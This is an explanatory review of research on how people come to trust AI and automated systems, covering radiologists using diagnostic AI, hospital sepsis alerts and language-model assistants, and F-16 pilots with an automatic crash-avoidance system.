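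Before the session, participants answered questions about their trust in AI and willingness to delegate to it. Those with more trust felt more confident in their results afterwards (a rank correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match) and were more satisfied with the AI, but their work was no more complete or valid. How much they actually delegated mattered more than their stated trust. Participants who stayed closely involved finished less of the task but understood their work better. Two designers finished everything but could not answer any of the questions about how their model worked.

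Seven of the 12 participants with less expertise stayed less involved than they had said they would. However, they had been describing their usual work, so the unfamiliar task may explain some of the mismatch.

The study did not randomly assign participants to trust the AI more or less, so it cannot show that trust causes misplaced confidence. It also cannot separate the effects of trust and expertise, because participants with more expertise tended to have more trust, and only one combined high expertise with low trust. Managers still have reason for caution, because an employee's confidence in a piece of AI-assisted work may reflect their attitude to AI more than the quality of the work.

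### One word for several kinds of evidence

A reviewer could easily label all these experiments "human-AI teaming", although the radiologists did not work in teams. Hughes and Habli sorted the experiments in their review into five types of team and wrote a checklist to help researchers specify which type they studied. In *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether studies that use the same label can support the same claim.

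From a collection of 419 papers, 86 were chosen and read in full. Based on titles, abstracts and other basic details, 74 of the 86 had seemed to offer core evidence about how people work with AI. After the full reading, 36 of the 74 were removed from the core group. Sixteen of these helped explain a mechanism but did not directly support the main claim, 12 were background or theory, and eight did not describe the people and their relations clearly enough to classify. Four papers that had looked marginal were added to the core group.

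Of the 86 papers, 27 studied one person with one AI, and 14 of these used team-level terms for their outcomes, such as teamwork or coordination. So did 20 of the 23 papers about teams with several people. A search for those terms would therefore mix studies of teams with studies of individuals. Shi and colleagues give the example of two medical experiments. In the first, endoscopists reviewed videos with and without AI support. In the second, physicians and nurses worked in simulated intensive-care teams of four with an AI agent. Only the second could show whether a nurse speaks up when the AI seems wrong.

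Only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see the AI's output. This matters because a nurse can dismiss a private alert without explanation, but may behave differently if a manager is looking at the same screen.

Shi and colleagues chose papers in which they expected such confusion to matter, so their counts do not show how common it is across the field. Classifying the papers also took judgement. Before the lead researcher settled disagreements, one pair of coders agreed on the type of human arrangement in nine of 16 papers, and another pair in seven of 15. The count of team-level terms is based on the words used in the papers, which may differ from what the studies measured.

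Shi and colleagues identified five mechanism paths from their reading. Each path is a way that an AI's role and the relations between people lead to a particular kind of result. The ward's alert system could follow any of them, depending on how the hospital uses it.

- Advisory calibration: one person receives advice and keeps the decision. A nurse reads an alert on a phone and decides whether to call the physician. Studies of this path can show how well one person's reliance matches the AI's performance.
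- Shared coordination: the whole team sees the output and can respond to it. If the alert appears on a screen by the bed, a nurse can say aloud that it looks wrong. Here researchers can study trust within the team and how well its members work together.
- Task orchestration: the AI allocates work, for instance by setting the order of the morning round. The evidence concerns workload, efficiency and how people hand tasks over.
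- Collective facilitation: people select, revise and combine the AI's contributions. Staff might rework an AI's draft care plan in a meeting, and researchers could then study what the group learned or produced.
- Supervisory accountability: somebody with authority sees a record of the AI's advice and the person's response, and can question it. A review after a patient's death is one example. Such studies can support claims about accountability and trust in an institution.

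The radiology and trauma experiments and Yan and colleagues' rankings all concern advice to one person. Georganta and Ulfert studied teams, which comes closer to shared coordination. None of these experiments included a supervisor who would later ask participants to justify themselves, so they can't show how people use an AI when they expect to have to do that.

Shi and colleagues also give five questions for deciding whether findings should be grouped together. The table lists the answers for the three-person fitness-app teams and the trauma decisions.

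| Question | Fitness-app teams of three | Trauma decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Authority: who can accept or reject the AI's output? | The team, by agreement | Each participant alone |
| Expertise: who knows what? | Students, each with facts the others lack | Trained clinicians, from trainees to senior doctors |
| Stability: how long do people work together? | One session of about 90 minutes | They do not work together |
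| Visibility: who sees the AI's output? | Every member, in the chat | Only the participant |
| Stakes: what follows from a mistake? | A smaller bonus | No harm to a real patient |

The two experiments differ on every row of the table, so it would be a mistake to combine them into a general finding about whether people trust AI teammates. The fitness-app experiment is evidence about early trust among equals who share a chat, and the trauma experiment is evidence about how a trained person working alone uses advice. A real trauma team has features of both, since several people share the room, but it also has leaders and a patient.

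Neither experiment used a working AI, which the checklist does not mention. A student played the developer, and a script produced the trauma recommendations. People might react differently to the odd mistakes that real software makes. Georganta and Ulfert acknowledge that even a student who follows the rules for a chatbot may respond in ways that a chatbot would not, for example in a disagreement.

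### What the laboratory offers in return

The strongest argument for experiments is that random assignment should make the groups alike on average, apart from whether they work with an AI. In a field study of a hospital, the nurses who follow an AI most often may also be the newest or the busiest, and researchers would struggle to separate the effect of the AI from the effects of inexperience or workload. Georganta and Ulfert add that it is difficult in the field to distinguish trust in one teammate from trust in the whole team and to follow how one leads to the other.

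Experiments also let researchers repeat a case. In one version of their study, Agarwal and colleagues had the same radiologist read the same X-ray with and without AI, at least two weeks apart. They detected the double counting by comparing the radiologist's judgements with and without the AI's prediction. This comparison is harder to make in a hospital, where a patient normally receives one diagnosis and then treatment.

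Knowing the correct answer to each case is just as important, because it often cannot be found in hospital records. Agarwal and colleagues point out that most chest conditions have no definitive test, and that when there is one, whether a patient gets it depends on the radiologist's recommendation. A hospital may therefore learn least about the patients whom a radiologist wrongly cleared. Experimenters can also give wrong advice on purpose, as Mastrianni and colleagues did, and count how often people follow it, which would be unethical when treating a real injured child.

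The "known" answers vary in quality, however. Agarwal and colleagues combined the opinions of five experienced chest radiologists. Mastrianni and colleagues had two physicians review whether a transfusion was needed, and dropped four candidate cases on which they disagreed. Experimenters need clear answers to score decisions, but dropping disputed cases also removes some of the situations in which coworkers would be most likely to argue about the AI.

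Some results are more likely than others to hold outside the laboratory. Double counting is likely to occur in hospitals too, because the radiologist and the AI look at the same image there as well. The experiment also resembled normal work, since the participants were professionals using software similar to their own, and many radiologists already work remotely. However, a radiologist who used one AI for years and found out which diagnoses were right could learn when its predictions add useful information.

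Rates and averages carry over less well because they depend on the researchers' choices. Mastrianni and colleagues selected borderline cases and made the AI wrong a quarter of the time. A doctor who works with an AI that errs once in a hundred cases has fewer chances to learn that it can fail, and may check it less. The study's figures are therefore not a reliable estimate of how often doctors in a real emergency department would follow bad advice.

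An effect found in the laboratory could even reverse at work. Fear of blame might lead a trainee to follow AI advice they would reject in an online experiment, while a senior doctor who scorns the system might lead the whole team to reject its advice. An experiment on individuals can't show which influence is stronger.

Experiments can include some of the missing conditions. Physicians and nurses took part as a team in the intensive-care simulation, and Mastrianni and colleagues propose in-person simulations and studies of whole teams as further work. Such a study could randomly assign some trauma teams to work under a rule that the hospital records and reviews every override. If those teams followed wrong advice more often than the others, the rule would be the likely cause. But the simulation would last only hours, while a hospital team has months to see who was right, discuss it and decide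 whose judgement to trust.

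## Hospital staff and diagnostic AI: studies by observation and interview

Researchers who spend months in a hospital can see things that a simulation leaves out, such as whether staff look at an AI's output at all, what they do when they disagree with it, and what they tell their colleagues.

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed 40 radiologists at a large US teaching hospital they call Urbanside. Over ten months from January 2019, they spent more than 500 hours there and took notes on more than 1,000 diagnoses. They also held 33 interviews, 21 of them informal conversations during work. The radiologists were training junior doctors and often explained their reasoning aloud, so the researchers heard doubts that a written report would leave out.

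### Three departments and their AI tools

Three departments each had an AI tool that had roughly matched radiologists' performance in published studies. One department looked for lung cancer and another for breast cancer. The third estimated the bone age of children who were growing slowly, which helps doctors decide whether to give a child growth hormone. The radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the AI's result, which came without reasons.

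| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | CT scan in thin slices, viewable from several angles | Eight mammogram images, sometimes ultrasound | One X-ray of the hand |
| AI's output | Circles around suspected nodules | Shapes on suspicious areas | An age in years and months, and "normal" or "abnormal" |
| Disagreement with the radiologist | Most cases observed | Large majority of cases observed | About two-thirds of cases |
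| Usual response to disagreement | Close examination, often a changed opinion | A brief look, then dismissal | A second look at the same X-ray, opinion kept |

Disagreeing with the AI made radiologists less certain in all three departments. One breast radiologist could not see why the AI had marked some calcium deposits but not others that looked identical. The bone-age radiologists had considered their task easy and welcomed the tool, but after using it they wondered whether they were reading bone ages correctly. They assess age in one-year steps, using a textbook of standard images, and could not understand how the AI arrived at an answer such as 11 years and 8 months. Two of them gave up trying to work out whether it took account of the wrist bones, which some radiologists there considered a less reliable guide than the fingers.

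The lung radiologists felt relieved when the AI agreed with them. One said that if neither the radiologist nor the AI had found a nodule, the report was safe to write. That confidence may have been partly misplaced, since both findings were based on the same scan.

### How radiologists questioned a result

Only the lung radiologists regularly used the AI's results in their final diagnosis. They did so through what Lebovitz and colleagues call AI interrogation practices, which are ways of relating the AI's claim to one's own knowledge. When the AI circled a spot that the radiologist had not marked, the radiologist typically went through these steps:

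1. Enlarge the circled area.
2. Scroll back and forth through the neighbouring slices. A white spot that continues from slice to slice is probably a blood vessel, while one that ends abruptly may be a nodule.
3. Change the contrast to judge the spot's density, size and shape.
4. Compare earlier scans, if there are any. A spot that has not grown in five years is probably harmless.
5. Accept the AI's result, reject it, or combine it with the original opinion.

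One radiologist examined three unexpected circles in this way, rejected one and added the other two to the diagnosis. Another found that two circles marked normal parts of the ribcage and reported the original diagnosis with more confidence.

These steps give the radiologist separate evidence about whether there is a nodule, but they don't show why the AI circled the spot. Gathering such evidence is possible with a CT scan, which offers many views of the same tissue, but much harder with a single X-ray of a hand. The bone-age radiologists could do little except look at the X-ray and the textbook again. The tool's developers could have provided maps of the areas that most influenced each result, but the hospital had not installed this feature.

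Questioning the AI took extra time, though Lebovitz and colleagues did not measure how much. Radiologists normally ask a colleague for a second opinion only when they have serious doubts, but the AI gave one on every patient, even in simple cases. A breast radiologist saw more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each, so one extra minute per patient would have added more than 100 minutes to the day. After years of seeing the AI mark harmless tissue, most breast radiologists considered the checks a waste of time. The lung radiologists were also busy, but they thought the extra work was worthwhile because the AI sometimes found nodules they had missed. When a fault made the AI unavailable, one of them phoned a technician, put the scan aside to wait, and only reluctantly wrote the report without the AI.

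Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference between departments: how far the AI reduced radiologists' uncertainty, how much time they had, and how much other evidence they could examine. Attitudes to technology were similar in all three departments, so enthusiasm does not explain the difference. But the departments differed in disease, images, workload and software at once, so observation could not show which of these mattered most. A more direct test would be to give some breast radiologists fewer patients and see whether they began to question the AI.

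### Ignoring the AI and accepting it without reflection

Lebovitz and colleagues classify radiologists as "unengaged" both when they dismiss every mark the AI makes and when they copy every mark into the report, because in neither case do they compare the AI's findings with their own. Those who dismiss every mark reach the diagnosis they would have reached alone, with an extra step, while those who copy every mark sign the AI's diagnosis.

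The researchers argue that unengaged use is a form of automation, even though a person formally remains in charge. This fits radiologists who copy the AI's answer better than those who dismiss it, because the work of those who dismiss it is not automated at all. Nearly all the examples from the breast and bone-age departments are of dismissal, so the study offers much less evidence about unthinking acceptance.

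A log would record one override whether a lung radiologist rejected an AI's circle after examining it for two minutes or a breast radiologist rejected an AI's mark at a glance.

Engaging with an AI tool does not guarantee well-calibrated trust in it. If a tool marks mostly harmless tissue, dismissing its marks quickly may save hours and lead to few missed diagnoses. The lung radiologists may have persuaded themselves that some false nodules were real, and Lebovitz and colleagues warn that engaged professionals could reproduce an AI's errors over time. The hospital seldom learned enough about patients' later health to settle such questions. In one case, a breast radiologist called a patient back because of an area that the AI had not marked. A week later, a colleague looked at new images and judged the area harmless. The AI's result was consistent with that judgement, but only long-term follow-up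 could confirm it.

### What managers trusted

The radiologists who used these tools judged them one patient at a time, whereas those who choose a hospital's tools start from overall accuracy. In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) followed 23 managers at Urbanside for 11 months as they evaluated five AI tools. The researchers attended 31 meetings and conducted 22 interviews. The managers were medically trained, and most still diagnosed patients daily or weekly.

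They began with the area under the curve, or AUC. For a tool that gives each patient a risk score, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool would score 1. Developers reported an AUC of 0.93 for a mammogram tool, 0.11 higher than that of radiologists, and 0.989 for a bone-age tool.

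An AUC depends on the ground truth, the labels that specify the right answer for each image. Managers first checked who had provided these labels and how experienced those people were. They then ran pilots in which the hospital's own experts labelled the images, and all five tools fell short of expectations. One tool for outlining brain tumours included part of the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour.

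When the managers looked for an explanation, they found that the labels were less certain than they had assumed. Experts reading images for the mammogram tool's developers had not looked at the patient's earlier mammograms, an omission that would count as malpractice in a clinic. Some tasks had no definite answer. Radiologists follow different standards for the edge of a brain tumour, and no further test can establish a child's true bone age. A biopsy or years of follow-up can show whether a patient had breast cancer, but these are expensive and often unavailable.

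Errors in the expert labels used to test an AI can make its reported accuracy misleading. Suppose an expert labels 100 scans as showing a disease or not, and 90 of the labels are right. If an AI agrees with 95 of the labels, its developers will report 95% accuracy, whichever five it disagrees with. If the expert was wrong in all five, the AI is right on 95 scans. If the expert was right in all five, the AI is right on only 85, because it has also repeated all ten of the expert's errors.

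The hospital's pilots had the same problem, because they compared the tools with Urbanside's own experts. A poor result showed that a tool disagreed with those experts, which is a reason for caution but not proof that the tool was wrong.

In the end, the managers weighed risks and benefits. They continued with the brain tumour tool because they considered their existing way of measuring tumours very poor, and with the bone-age tool because the task lacked a firm standard. They also continued with a tool that moved urgent chest X-rays to the front of the queue, since a radiologist would still make the diagnosis if the tool wrongly marked a patient as urgent, although missing an urgent patient would be more serious. The future of two breast cancer tools was less clear because managers could not tell whether the benefits would justify the errors and extra work.

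Managers and users can disagree about a tool without either misunderstanding the evidence. Published tests of the bone-age tool examined in the 2022 study found that it matched radiologists' verdicts of "normal" or "abnormal" more than 95% of the time, yet Urbanside's radiologists disagreed with its age estimates in most cases. Both findings can be true because an estimate that differs by several months may still fall within the normal range. A manager deciding whether to buy the tool might reasonably rely on the 95% figure, but a radiologist has to explain a particular age to another doctor.

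A leader of AI research at Urbanside told the researchers that good performance made explanations unnecessary. In Lee and See's terms, this person's trust was based on performance, while the radiologists also wanted to know about process, or how the AI worked. The managers in the 2021 study were mostly radiologists too, so what people want to know about an AI may depend more on the decision they have to make than on their profession.

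### One alert from model to nurse to physician

Physicians in the emergency department of Duke University Hospital in North Carolina heard the results of an AI system, Sepsis Watch, from a nurse by phone, whereas Urbanside's radiologists saw their AI's results directly. The hospital introduced Sepsis Watch in November 2018 to detect sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which an infection leads to organ failure, and which must be treated quickly.

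Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) report in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* that earlier automatic warnings had tired staff out without improving patients' outcomes. The team therefore sent the new alerts to rapid response nurses, who help with deteriorating patients throughout the hospital. To get better performance, clinical leaders also accepted a model that could not produce explanations for its predictions, partly because the recommended treatment for sepsis is largely the same whatever the cause.

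Sandhu, Lin and colleagues interviewed eight of these nurses and seven emergency physicians in early 2019 for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020). Their accounts let the reader follow an alert about a patient who comes in with a cough.

Every hour, the model estimates the patient's risk of developing sepsis within the next four hours. It uses vital signs, test results, medical history, and the tests and drugs staff have ordered. The patient appears on the nurse's tablet as a red card, which means high risk. The nurse is elsewhere in the hospital and has to decide how far to trust the model.

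Most of the nurses thought the sepsis warning system was accurate. They had seen flagged patients later turn out to have sepsis, and the project team had given them figures on the system's success. Even so, some felt uncomfortable calling a physician about a patient with little information on file, so they waited for more test results. Waiting made them more confident but used up some of the time the early warning was supposed to provide.

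The nurse then reads the patient's record and calls the emergency physician in charge. The physician has to trust the nurse as well as the model, and often has not worked with that nurse before. To make the calls more welcome, nurses avoided the end of a shift, grouped several patients into one call, and asked whether it was a good time. Some mentioned details from the patient's record to show that they had looked into the case and were not just passing on an alert.

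If a physician asks why a patient is high risk, the nurse cannot explain how the model reached its result. If the physician doubts the alert, the nurse might not argue. One nurse explained that the physician knew the patient, while the nurse was only looking at a screen. A nurse can therefore trust the model more than the physician does and still defer to the physician.

Physicians thought less of the model. One said that ordering blood cultures, a test for infection in the blood, reliably led to a call an hour later. Sendak and colleagues confirm that the model used staff's own orders as inputs because they made its predictions more accurate. An alert prompted by such an order may well be correct, but the physician learns little from it they did not already suspect. Other physicians had received calls about patients with different illnesses, or no call about patients who later needed intensive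 care.

If the physician agrees that the patient probably has sepsis, they still have to tell the junior doctor and the bedside nurse, who may both be busy elsewhere. The patient moves to the treatment list only after the physician confirms, and the rapid response nurse then checks that staff complete each step on time. The staff who give the treatment may know only that the physician has asked for it, so they need to trust the physician rather than the AI.

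The nurses and physicians may have held different opinions of the model partly because they saw different patients. Nurses who also worked in intensive care saw the flagged patients who had become seriously ill, which made the model's successes memorable. Emergency physicians dealt with the false alarms, so neither group saw a representative sample. The hospital had also trained the nurses in person and involved them in the design, while most physicians had learned about the system through meetings and emails. Several physicians asked to hear about patients they had missed and the model had caught, which would have given them some of the evidence the nurses already had.

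Having a person relay the model's alerts has benefits and drawbacks. Physicians said they often ignored pop-up alerts but paid attention to a call, and that they watched a patient more closely even when they did not believe the model. But every call interrupted other work, and early on some physicians worried about lawsuits if they decided against treatment. After the interviews, the hospital stopped requiring a call when the physician had already started treatment or clearly ruled out sepsis.

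Four of the 15 people interviewed had helped to develop Sepsis Watch, and three of them were nurses, so the nurses' favourable view may partly reflect pride in their own work. Sandhu and colleagues acknowledge that this could have biased the results. The researchers also belonged to the institution that built the system, so staff may have hesitated to criticise it in interviews.

### Trust without an explanation

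A second sepsis system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), sent alerts straight to the clinicians treating the patient. After an alert, a physician had to confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information arrived. In *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses at a 285-bed community hospital in the north-eastern United States, all of whom had used TREWS for at least six months.

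None of the clinicians fully understood how the system worked. Some wrongly believed it checked whether measurements had crossed fixed limits, as the hospital's previous system had done. The clinicians were not very worried about their incomplete understanding, and they did not expect an explanation of a particular alert to change their decision. The screen marked the most important measurements with a star, but clinicians had little time to explore such features.

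Clinicians' trust in TREWS came partly from watching how it behaved with different kinds of patients and from being able to question its developers and ask for changes. Many had started using it because a colleague or head of department recommended it, and some wanted to know whether the patients in the validation studies resembled their own. They regarded the final diagnosis as their own responsibility and described the system as a "second pair of eyes" that could suggest a possibility without making the decision.

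This seems to contradict the radiologists' frustration with unexplained results. A likely reason for the difference is that clinicians could examine the patient after a TREWS alert. At the clinicians' request, the developers had also made the system wait for a sign of organ trouble before alerting anyone, so there was usually something to verify. Sepsis Watch alerted staff to patients who still looked well, and clinicians there were uneasy about predictions they couldn't confirm. The lung radiologists, unlike the bone-age radiologists, could also check the AI's results against further evidence. In these hospitals, having a practical way to check a result may have mattered more than knowing how the AI produced it.

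Waiting for visible signs can delay action, because an alert that a physician can easily confirm may arrive later than one they cannot. When Henry and colleagues asked what would persuade clinicians to act before symptoms appeared, the answers included evidence from clinical trials and the experience of dismissing an alert for a patient who later turned out to have sepsis.

Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS produced 31,591 alerts, and clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them. Dismissing an alert counted as an evaluation, so this figure shows only that clinicians responded. Sepsis was confirmed in 38% of the evaluated alerts, which leaves more than 17,000 where it was not. Clinicians could still regard the system as reliable because they were comparing it with its predecessor. At other hospitals, fewer than 20% of patients flagged by rules similar to the predecessor's had sepsis.

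Several clinicians feared that colleagues would stop thinking for themselves, and one said they had seen it happen. People may notice over-reliance more easily in others than in themselves, so the interviews cannot show how common it was. Henry and colleagues studied one hospital where adoption was unusually high. Henry and a co-author, Saria, had helped develop an earlier version of the sepsis score, and the paper lists the company Bayesian Health as an author affiliation.

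*Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care* (Draeger, Fleischmann-Struzek and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 studies of health workers' views and likewise found that opinions of sepsis alerts depended partly on occupation. Some staff thought the alerts were more useful to less experienced colleagues. The emergency physicians at Duke similarly recommended Sepsis Watch for trainees and for hospitals with fewer resources.

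### Language-model assistants

The interviews about both sepsis systems took place in 2018 and 2019. Hospitals have since introduced assistants based on large language models, which answer questions in ordinary language and draft documents. The institute that built Sepsis Watch now runs one called Scout. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Scout answers a clinician's question about one patient's record and links each claim to its source. Scout does not diagnose or recommend treatment. Duke gave physicians and other practitioners general access in July 2026, and 1,768 people used it for the first time in the next 29 days.

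Physicians use Scout directly, without a nurse as intermediary. They choose when to ask, which avoids the interruptions that Sepsis Watch caused, but they have to check the answer without a colleague who has already read the record. Opening the source for a claim is easier than working out why an AI circled a spot on a scan. Reading the source can show that the claim is false, but not that the answer left out something important elsewhere in the record.

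People may also learn which tasks to give an assistant. Souaid, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine*, surveyed clinicians at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, at the start and end of a two-month trial of ChatGPT Enterprise. At the start, 11 of 20 respondents mentioned using it for clinical reasoning, compared with 5 of 17 at the end, when documentation and summaries had become the most common use. The researchers interpret this as calibration, in which clinicians moved towards tasks where the tool was helpful and mistakes mattered less. But the surveys were anonymous and fewer than half of those eligible answered the second, so the change may reflect who replied. One respondent described having to "double and triple check" the tool's work.

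Many physicians now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes. Most outpatient physicians interviewed for *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* said they trusted the scribe but checked its notes. Others admitted they probably trusted it too much. One physician assumed it recorded consultations accurately even in languages the physician did not speak. For some, careful checking took up much of the time the scribe was meant to save, a problem the breast radiologists had also faced.

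Clinicians' accounts are more believable because there is evidence that they edit the AI's drafts. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* cites earlier work in which clinicians edited frequently, though their habits varied between individuals and specialties. But editing is an imperfect sign of checking, because a physician may improve the wording of a note and miss a wrong dose.

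Colleagues influence how people use these tools. *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, a study of clinicians' online discussions, quotes one clinician who credited the group's success with AI to informatics experts on the team who had taught the others. Another asked whether the clinician or the developer was responsible for an error that was missed in review. In *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit*, staff discussed using scribes to record ward rounds and handovers, where several people would depend on the same note. Some hoped for more complete records, while others would use a scribe only if its notes needed little editing. These were expectations about a future system, and they may change once a team works with the notes.

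Experience may affect how much people check. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) recorded how kidney specialists and obstetricians used a system called AICare. Senior clinicians did significantly more active checking than junior ones. One senior physician used it to confirm a line of thought rather than to produce an answer. At Urbanside, by contrast, senior and junior radiologists used the AI in similar ways. The difference may come from the tools. AICare let clinicians click through a patient's measurements over time, and experienced clinicians may know better what to look for.

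Clinicians' stated views of AI in general can differ from how they come to trust a particular system. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a study of acute care, 79% of respondents agreed that understanding how AI produces its output increases trust, while 47% agreed that AI systems are reliable and accurate. The study interprets this gap as a sign that trust depends on transparency, but a person could agree with the first statement and not the second without contradiction. The clinicians who had used TREWS for months attached much less importance to explanations.

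### Measuring correct reliance

Physicians who say they check everything may still miss most of the AI's errors. The interviews at Duke, at Urbanside and about TREWS did not measure missed errors, but an experiment reported in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) did. In that experiment, 46 physicians answered questions first alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

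The model cited sources, and the physicians rated whether each source supported its answer. They were more likely to accept the model's answer, right or wrong, when they judged that a source supported it. When they had been wrong and the model was right, they switched to its answer 77% of the time with a supporting source and 34% of the time without one. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 35% of the time with a supporting source and 92% of the time without one.

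The physicians decided which sources were supportive, and those who already found an answer plausible may have judged its sources generously, so the experiment can't show that the citations caused the whole difference. If they did, citations would lead to 43 more correct decisions for every 100 cases in which the model could correct the physician, and 57 fewer for every 100 in which it could mislead them. Citations would then improve decisions overall only if cases of the first kind were at least a third more common than cases of the second. A hospital introducing an assistant with citations would need to know this ratio for its own staff and patients, and couldn't learn it by asking physicians whether they check the sources.

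## Fighter pilots and an automatic crash-avoidance system: a study over several years

When an F-16, a US fighter jet, is about to hit the ground, its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control without the pilot's approval, steers clear and hands control back. Pilots have no chance to check the system's decision before it acts, whereas physicians can usually examine the patient before they act on an AI's advice. The pilot's main choice is whether to fly with the system switched on.

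Auto-GCAS follows rules that engineers wrote in advance, and it does not learn or adapt to the pilot. Studies of it still help us understand AI teammates, because few other studies have followed, over several years, people's trust in an autonomous system that their lives depend on. Researchers from the US Air Force, NASA and California State University, Northridge, first studied the people who built and tested Auto-GCAS, then spent three years surveying and interviewing the pilots who flew with it.

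### How the system works and why pilots resisted it

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, overloaded with tasks or unconscious after a hard turn. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe how Auto-GCAS responds:

1. It locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain.
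2. It projects the aircraft's path over the map.
3. It builds a profile of the nearby ground.
4. It compares the path with the profile to see whether a collision is imminent.
5. If so, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and returns control once the danger has passed.

Earlier systems only warned the pilot. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, and a disoriented one may respond with the wrong manoeuvre. Needless warnings also led pilots to switch these systems off. A review for the US Defense Department in 2005–06 found that warning systems had not changed the rate of such crashes, and that only Auto-GCAS would let fighter aircraft meet the department's target for reducing accidents.

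The system nevertheless met "fierce resistance" from pilots, according to *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation published by ASASI, a society of air safety investigators. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* (Koltai, Ho and colleagues, 2014) reports some of the reasons test pilots gave. Fighter pilots learn to rely on themselves and dislike losing control of the aircraft, especially when they don't need help. Some people in the Air Force also believed that these crashes weeded out weak pilots, and that good pilots therefore did not need the system. Nearly every test pilot mentioned a colleague who had died in such a crash, but some described the system as a benefit to other pilots and did not mention their own safety.

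### The nuisance criterion

The designers ranked three principles: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. They put avoiding collisions last because pilots could switch off a system that got in their way.

To find out when an automatic recovery would interfere with flying, test pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up at their own limit of comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which helped show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The engineers used these flights to derive a rule for recoveries. A recovery must use much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre, and it counts as a nuisance if it starts more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it would still clear the ground.

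Time is a better way to define a nuisance than height above the ground, which previous designers had used, because aircraft approach the ground at different speeds. In 1.5 seconds, an aircraft covers 150 metres at 100 metres per second and 300 metres at 200 metres per second.

The criterion also rules out warnings. Even a pilot who is fully aware of the situation needs at least two seconds to reliably begin a proper recovery. A warning that left enough time would come at least half a second too early to meet the criterion. Niedober and colleagues conclude that no warning system could be free of nuisances, so the aircraft had to recover by itself. The designers made the system less intrusive by giving it more control for a shorter time.

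In return, they accepted a smaller margin of safety. The terrain map, the sensors and the model of the aircraft's recovery all contain errors, and the 1.5 seconds have to cover them. If the combined error amounts to two seconds of flight, starting the recovery 1.5 seconds ahead is too late. Starting three seconds ahead would save the aircraft, but it would also interrupt many pilots who were about to pull up themselves.

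The criterion also removes most of the conflict between the pilot's goals and the system's actions. Five seconds from the ground, a pilot attacking a target may want to continue, while a system set to act early would pull up. The designers avoided this conflict by having the system wait until the last second and a half, when the pilot wants to pull up too. Chiou and John Lee would call the earlier situation a cooperation problem and the later one a coordination problem.

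### What the test pilots and engineers thought

*AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems*, an Air Force article (Lachance, 2015), reports that the first case studies took place in 2012–2014 and covered test pilots, engineers and managers. Koltai and colleagues studied 15 test pilots, who had worked with Auto-GCAS for a median of 2.5 years. The researchers used questionnaires and interviews, and observed test missions, conferences and social events. Niedober and colleagues surveyed 15 engineers and interviewed 12 of them.

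Both groups marked their past and present trust on a graph of trust against the system's capability, where a diagonal line represented perfect calibration. On average, people in both groups started below the line, with too little trust, and moved closer to it as they gained experience. They ended slightly below it, which they attributed to the "healthy skepticism" that their professions teach. But the participants rated both their own trust and the system's capability, so the graph shows how well calibrated they believed they were.

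The test pilots accepted more automation than their culture would suggest. When asked for the highest level of automation they would be comfortable with in Auto-GCAS, 64% chose a level at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did. Pilots with the least experience of the system gave the lowest ratings.

Reputation affected trust before a pilot had flown with the system. Test pilots who respected its engineers said that this made them trust it in advance, and they were more willing to believe a fellow pilot who recommended a new technology than a manager or an engineer. Rumours could also damage trust. Koltai and colleagues heard gossip that Auto-GCAS did not work, although none of the aircraft that had crashed carried it. Some pilots thought they had flown with it when they had used a different system with a similar name.

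Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that the test pilots and engineers may have been too positive about Auto-GCAS because they had helped to develop it. Pilots who found it already installed in their aircraft could have reacted differently.

### Three years with operational pilots

The Air Force introduced Auto-GCAS in its F-16s in September 2014. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises the field study that followed, in which Air Force researchers and their partners sampled about 500 F-16 pilots between 2015 and 2018.

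| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey responses | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Interviews | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Trust in the system | Varied widely, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high among all groups of pilots |
| Pilots who had experienced an activation | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |

Even in the third year, about two-thirds of pilots had never experienced the system taking over, so their trust must have come largely from something other than being rescued or interrupted by it.

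Stories about the system were one source of pilots' trust. In February 2015, news reports credited Auto-GCAS with saving an F-16 in Syria, and ASASI's presentation reports four confirmed saves. According to Lyons, the tipping point came in the second year, when pilots saw video of the system saving a student. By the third year the video had become "kind of legendary". In laboratory experiments, people's trust in an AI followed that of a colleague they trusted, but pilots who watched this video could also judge the evidence for themselves.

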